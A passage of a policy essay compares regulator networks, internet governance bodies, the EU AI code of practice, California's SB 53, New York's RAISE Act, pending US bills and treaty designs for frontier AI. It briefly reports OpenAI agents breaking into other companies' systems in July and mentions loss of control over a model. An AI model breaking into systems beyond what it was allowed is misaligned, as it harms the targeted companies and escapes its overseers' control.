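### Networks of regulators

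Unlike the FSC, government regulators can turn a common standard into law at home. The clearest example is in finance. *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* explains that national financial regulators built informal networks because no treaty or world authority covered their work.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) links the agencies that police stock markets. No treaty established it, but its 124 ordinary members regulate over 95% of the world's securities markets, according to *The Power and Influence of IOSCO*. In *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, Bach and Newman (2010) studied how rules against insider trading (buying or selling shares using secret information about a company) spread through 116 countries between 1977 and 2006.

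Countries whose regulators had direct ties to powerful foreign regulators were more likely to adopt insider trading rules. Countries that belonged to IOSCO were more likely to enforce the rules they had adopted, which is a better result than a new law on paper. This suggests that pressure from a powerful partner encourages adoption, while advice from a wider network helps with enforcement. These findings are only correlations, however. A government might have both joined IOSCO and prosecuted insider traders because it wanted to attract foreign investors.

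The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks should hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. If a bank has lent $100 and has $8 of capital, it can lose $8 before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. The committee cannot order any country to adopt its standards, but it publishes each member's progress in adopting them and sends teams to compare national rules with the agreed standards.

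After the 2008 financial crisis, the members of the Basel Committee agreed on stricter standards, known as Basel III. The final parts were due to take effect on 1 January 2023. According to the Committee, by the end of September 2025 the revised rules on credit risk were in force in about 80% of member jurisdictions, and those on market risk in nearly 40%. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* reported that only about a third had all the revised standards fully in place, and that India and Turkey had none of them fully in effect.

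Some of the richest members were late as well. The EU postponed its market risk rules twice, from 2025 to 2027, according to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*. On 1 December 2026 the US Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise its version, as EconoTimes reported in *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. When a large member delays, the others can complain or delay too, but they cannot force it to act.

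The rules that members did adopt seem to have helped. The Basel Committee (2022) found that banks had become more resilient, with larger gains at banks the reforms affected more. This is better evidence than a general improvement because it links the gains to the reforms. But the weakest banks also had the most room to improve, and the committee was evaluating its own work.

The AI safety institutes have the same loose structure as the Basel Committee, but most of them lack the enforcement powers of its members. A bank supervisor can fine a bank or take away its licence, so a standard that the supervisor accepts in Basel can become compulsory in its own country. If the safety institutes agreed on a limit for dangerous capabilities, most of them would have to ask their legislatures or the companies themselves to apply it.

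### How the internet's technical bodies decide

Kerry and colleagues, who argue for governing AI through networks, take the internet as their model. No central body governs it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers exchange data, and ICANN coordinates domain names.

Anyone can join the work of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) by subscribing to a mailing list. It has no formal members and takes no binding votes. An engineer proposes a standard, a working group debates it, and the group's chair decides whether there is "rough consensus". At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal to gauge opinion. The group must address technical objections, and one good argument can outweigh many supporters, but a few people cannot block a standard just by continuing to object. Participants can appeal if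 they think a chair has ignored an argument. After a wider review, a steering group approves the text, and companies decide for themselves whether to use it.

ICANN's process is more political. Working groups draft policies for domains such as .com and .org. A council of domain sellers, other businesses and non-commercial users then votes on them. If a large majority of the council approves a policy, ICANN's board must accept it unless more than two thirds of the directors vote against it. Governments give advice through a committee, and the board needs a 60% vote to reject advice that has the committee's full consensus. ICANN enforces its policies through contracts, so a company that sells domain names can lose its accreditation for breaking them.

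The US government supervised part of ICANN's work under a contract until 2016. In March 2014, after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance increased foreign resentment of this arrangement, the government announced it would give up the role. It refused to hand the role to other governments or an intergovernmental body. Companies, engineers, governments and civil society groups spent two years designing a replacement, which lets the organised groups within ICANN reject its budget and remove its directors. Four US states sued to stop the change, but a judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

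After the transition, domain names kept working as before. Kerry and colleagues regard the internet's experience as evidence that self-organised governance can last. Kerry himself worked on the transition, first as a government official and then at the law firm that advised on the new arrangements. The transition was also a fairly easy test, because the US government had rarely interfered in daily operations and ICANN is still subject to American courts.

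ICANN has had more trouble when its participants' interests conflict. Its contracts used to require domain sellers to publish the names and addresses of people who registered domains. Police and trademark owners wanted this information public, privacy groups objected, and the two sides argued for well over a decade. ICANN let sellers hide most of it only under the threat of fines from a strict EU privacy law. It adopted emergency rules allowing this in May 2018, eight days before the law took effect.

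### The NETmundial Initiative

An attempt to extend this kind of governance to wider questions failed. In April 2014 Brazil hosted NETmundial, a meeting where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners agreed on a non-binding statement of principles for the internet. Later that year ICANN, the World Economic Forum and Brazil's internet steering committee launched a permanent successor, the NETmundial Initiative, to find and promote solutions to internet policy problems.

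The founders planned a 25-member council with five permanent seats, including one for each founder. Critics compared the plan to the UN Security Council. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, declined to take a seat, partly because it thought the founders had designed the initiative from the top down. Others asked why the initiative was needed when the UN already ran an annual Internet Governance Forum. The initiative closed in 2016 without having achieved much.

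Anyone could ignore the NETmundial Initiative, but a company that wants to sell .com addresses needs ICANN's accreditation, even if it dislikes ICANN's procedures. Developers could likewise ignore a new AI forum unless it controlled something they needed.

### Why compatibility is easier than restraint

Companies mostly follow internet standards without being forced to, because other companies do and cheating would gain them nothing. If an email company invented its own message format, its customers could not write to anyone else and would soon leave. An AI developer that skips a safety test, by contrast, still has a working model and may release it earlier than its rivals, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

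Internet networks have followed the standards they need to get online more consistently than one that mainly protects others. In 2000 the IETF recommended that each network block outgoing data that carries a false return address, which attackers use to overwhelm websites while hiding where the attack comes from. The network that installs the filter pays for it, but the benefit goes to victims elsewhere. *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) found that at least a quarter of the networks it tested still let such data out 19 years later. Those same networks followed the IETF's standards for exchanging data, because they could not have been online otherwise.

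AI companies also cooperate readily when compatibility is the goal. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software. OpenAI and Google announced support for it within five months because their customers would benefit. The same companies have not agreed on a danger threshold at which they would all stop.

Kerry and colleagues accept that the internet is an imperfect guide to governing AI. They say AI raises "a much broader set of public policy issues" than making computers communicate, so governments should have a larger role. They also point out that the internet has spread harmful information, and that engineers had to add security and privacy protections later because the original design neglected them. Adding protections late is a more serious problem for AI than they allow, because engineers could repair a weakness in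 email after criminals had exploited it, but nobody could recall a dangerous model that people had already copied.

Self-regulation may work better when safety is a condition of access to a market. Web browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities to confirm that websites are genuine. In 2017 Google decided that Symantec, one of the largest, had not properly supervised the partners that issued certificates in its name. Google announced that its Chrome browser would gradually stop accepting Symantec's existing certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business that year. No law required Google to act, but it could detect the faulty certificates, and no certificate authority could survive if Chrome rejected its customers' websites.

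Cloud providers, large customers and insurers could put similar pressure on AI developers by refusing to deal with any that failed an agreed test. The pressure would be strongest on a start-up that rents all its computing power. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models and also run the largest cloud services, so the companies best placed to cut off a reckless developer would also have to enforce the rule against themselves.

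## Can voluntary networks and binding law be combined?

A public authority can punish an AI company for breaking a safety rule even if others wrote some of the rule's details. The EU let experts write a code that companies can follow to comply with its AI Act. California and New York made it a legal duty to publish safety frameworks, which companies had begun doing voluntarily. In other fields, governments have agreed to treaties that set general aims and leave the details to later agreements, but no such arrangement limits frontier AI yet.

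### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act places duties on every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Legislators left the details of how to do this to a code of practice.

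Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. More than 1,000 companies, researchers, campaigners and others commented. The final text came out in July 2025, two months after the AI Act's deadline. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks are unacceptable and give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model. They also agree to report incidents within set deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

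Companies choose whether to sign the code. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a signatory can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and convince the regulator in some other way that it complies.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, though it is still bound by the EU's AI Act. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

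It is too early to judge the code by its enforcement. Companies' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December 2026 it had held these powers for only four months, and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

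*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, calls the code "highly contested" and non-binding, and therefore vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. This understates the code's legal backing, since a company that abandoned it would still be subject to the Act. But the Commission decides how strictly to enforce the Act, and the EU has already postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

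Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether companies follow the code, because companies give their frameworks to the AI Office and do not have to publish them in full. Mistral signed the code but had no full public framework in June 2026. It may have given one to the AI Office, or it may not have needed one if none of its models counted as a systemic risk.

### Safety frameworks become law in California and New York

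California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and the state's attorney general enforces it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

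Each of these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. This addresses one problem with the voluntary frameworks, which some companies had revised without explanation. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

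The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study that recommended "trust but verify". Ziosi and twelve co-authors explain it in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Legislating too early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence about the risks. Legislators can use that evidence to write better laws. The Carnegie report acknowledges that California still needs stronger means of evaluating models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic.

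SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own framework, but the company chooses the framework's wording. Promising to pause at a measurable threshold carries more legal risk than promising to consider pausing "as appropriate", so the law could encourage vaguer promises. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models so capable at hacking. OpenAI said it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. If the framework had been purely voluntary, only OpenAI's reputation would have been at stake, but SB 53 lets the attorney general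 take such a dispute to court.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The Carnegie report says SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety rules? | Experts wrote the code; companies write frameworks that fit it | Each company | Each company |
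| Who sees the framework? | The AI Office | The public | The public |
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can the regulator withdraw a model? | Yes | No | No |

The EU could fine a company with revenue of $20 billion a year up to $600 million. In California, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, according to Steptoe, another law firm. The same company would take in that much in less than half an hour. A fine that small might persuade a company to file a report on time, but it would not outweigh the profit from releasing a model early.

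California may go further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator have introduced a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

### When does the threat of a law work?

Voluntary rules may also depend on laws that nobody has passed yet. In 2008 the political scientists Adrienne Héritier and Dirk Lehmkuhl examined the theory that self-regulation works in the "shadow of hierarchy", meaning that companies restrain themselves because they expect the state to impose something worse if they don't. The American nuclear operators' institute, which could bring in a regulator with the power to close a plant, fits this theory well.

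Suppose a federal AI law would cost a company $100 million. The company thinks Congress has a 60% chance of passing the law if the industry does nothing, and a 20% chance if the industry appears to regulate itself. Self-regulation cuts the law's expected cost from $60 million to $20 million, so the company gains from any voluntary measure that costs it less than $40 million. If the chances were 5% and 2%, self-regulation would be worth at most $3 million to the company.

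One worry about voluntary pledges is that they delay laws, since a company may spend money on a pledge to make a law less likely. The delay does no harm if the pledge protects the public as well as the law would, but a weak pledge lets the company put off the law at little expense. Legislators can reduce this danger by setting a date on which the law will take effect unless companies meet a measurable target.

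A threat also has to be believable, which depends partly on whether the government could enforce the law it threatens to pass. Wilkinson and colleagues note that regulators often lack the computing power and staff to check developers' claims. Britain gave its AI institute £100 million over two years, which they say is less than major AI companies spend in a week.

American experience supports both sides of this argument. The White House commitments of 2023 were meant to last until regulation replaced them, but three years later Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier AI. In California, however, voluntary frameworks gave legislators an existing practice to write into law, and companies that already had frameworks could hardly argue that writing one was impossible.

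### Washington after the September accord

Fear of a federal law is a weak explanation for the White House accord that company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. Twelve days earlier, Saxena (2026) had reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found little agreement among lawmakers on what to do. Companies may still have anticipated later federal legislation or worried about state laws. Days after the signing, Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

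The five-part outline for legislation that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published in November goes beyond oversight. Besides the risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators already described, it would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors, and it would pace frontier AI development more generally.

Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators inside the company, and Amodei describes such steps as a start on following the framework voluntarily. If these steps prove practical, legislators can require them of everyone, as California did with safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* took a similar position in June, proposing to add regular risk reports and independent evaluators to what California and New York already require. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports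 that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside the company.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that were under discussion by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
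|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model | Government approval | Models must meet government standards |
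| Limits on the pace of development? | No | No | Yes, if the regulator sets them |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. It would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate of progress assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, training a given model would take about a fifth as much computation by then.

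Supporters of federal regulation disagree about whether it should override state laws. In June, a draft called the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the override would make it do more harm than good. An override would spare companies from following different rules in different states, but it would also replace existing duties with a federal regime that might be weaker.

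Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan and others in July, and it also aimed for uniform national standards. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would have required independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on a developer's size. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally backed it. Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has a Republican sponsor.

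None of the three bills can pass quickly. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which makes the threat of a law more credible, but President Trump could veto one.

On 3 December, the same week the MONITOR and SAFE proposals appeared, company leaders agreed to the accord's first deadlines, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The timing fits the theory that companies make firmer promises when a law looks more likely. However, the task force had begun its 120-day programme in October, so the deadlines might have been agreed even without the bills.

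### A treaty that leaves the details for later

Governments can also combine general and detailed rules in stages. A framework treaty states a shared aim, requires members to report and sets up regular meetings. Members then negotiate protocols, which are separate treaties that set specific duties. Each state can accept or refuse each protocol. Technical bodies can update annexes to the protocols as knowledge improves. The ozone treaty grew out of an earlier convention in this way.

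The 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution is a useful test of this approach. The convention itself required no specific cuts. A 1985 protocol to it required members to reduce sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join the protocol, but they could not stop the others from going ahead. Members' emissions fell, but the political scientists Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova found in 2005 that the protocol had no detectable effect of its own. States seem to have joined because they were already willing to make the cuts.

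A framework treaty on AI could require each member to have frontier models tested for biological dangers. A protocol could say which models need a test and when a developer must withhold a model from release. A technical group with members from the safety institutes could choose and revise the test, so the treaty would not become outdated each time evaluators improved their methods. But a state could join the treaty without joining the protocol, which would contain the burdensome duty to withhold models.

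The Council of Europe's framework convention would be an awkward starting point for a limit on AI training because it leaves out most research and all national defence.

Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, would start with work that needs no treaty. Their paper for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, grew out of expert workshops in 2023. It proposes five components:

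1. A neutral technical organisation would track which laws, standards and practices are gaining acceptance around the world.
2. An authority with limited enforcement powers would promote compliance with global standards.
3. Organisations would get tools to assess and certify that they meet those standards.
4. Developers would keep producing software that helps to audit AI systems.
5. A Global AI Observatory would connect scientists with policymakers and take on work that no other body does.

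Only the second component, the authority with enforcement powers, would require an international treaty. Wallach and colleagues would prefer one, but argue that governments can't wait for it. Soft law lets states try out a commitment before formalising it, and a later treaty can build on institutions that already work.

Events since 2023 partly support the proposal. The OECD tracks AI policies, Singapore has accredited testers, and the UN's scientific panel does some of what the observatory would do, all without a new treaty. But no international authority can yet enforce a safety standard against a frontier developer. Wallach and colleagues correctly identified such an authority as the hardest of the five components to build, and progress on the other four has not yet led to one.

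### Can national laws add up to international control?

Frontier AI might need fewer laws than most global problems. All nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index belong to parent companies in the United States, China or France. If the United States, China and the EU each required and enforced a similar test, their laws could cover all nine companies without a treaty.

AI rules are already converging in some places. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, even though the US federal government has opposed state regulation. A company can use much of the same framework to comply with EU and Californian rules. The strictest regulator may influence practice elsewhere, since running one safety programme is often cheaper than running several. However, Wilkinson and colleagues point out that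 the "Brussels effect", in which the rest of the world adopts EU standards, has yet to appear for AI.

The safety institutes could bring national laws closer together by agreeing on a test that each government then makes compulsory at home, much as the Basel Committee's members do with bank rules.

National laws are less suited to limiting how powerful a model anyone may train, because each government would face the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. No government would have the right to inspect its rivals' data centres, and any of them could repeal its law without breaking a promise to the others. A published law is still a better signal than a company's pledge, because other governments can see when legislators weaken it, though they may not see when a regulator stops enforcing it or exempts a secret military project. Parallel laws could therefore support restraint where countries already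 trust one another, but China and the United States would probably need an agreement with inspections.

### Is a crisis necessary?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better treaty design can solve the problem. In their view, the United States has no incentive to restrain its own industry by treaty, China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights, and most other countries want access to AI more than they want limits on it. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. That crisis could be a financial crash, a mistake by an autonomous weapon or the loss of control over a model.

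The 1986 nuclear accident at Chernobyl led to binding agreements that the Cold War had previously blocked. Within five months, governments adopted two conventions, one requiring states to report accidents and the other on emergency help. A broader convention, on the safety of nuclear plants themselves, took until 1994. The 2008 financial crisis produced the Basel III rules, which many countries had still not fully adopted 17 years later.

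Crises can also fail to produce cooperation, and Wilkinson and colleagues treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. They conclude that a response works best when officials define the event as a shared problem, a trusted authority takes charge, institutions for cooperation already exist and the main parties' interests align. An AI disaster that the United States blamed on China might meet none of these conditions.

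Their paper came out in March 2026, before two events that tested its argument. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and Bullock describes a remarkable shift in the American debate afterwards. In July OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. The accord and the three bills followed within five months, but no treaty did. This supports the claim that shocks matter, but it also shows that governments and companies can act on a warning before a catastrophe. Wilkinson and colleagues could answer that neither event was severe enough to make the great powers cooperate. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because anyone can say after each failure that the crisis was too small.

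They recommend preparing for a crisis now. Governments would draft treaties, including red lines, and give safety institutes formal powers to respond. Companies and governments would develop ways to shut down a dangerous model quickly, and rival states would set up private channels between their experts. Chatham House suggests that the draft treaties could leave enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty to be settled when governments approve them. This would make drafting easier, but governments would then have to settle the most contentious questions during an emergency.
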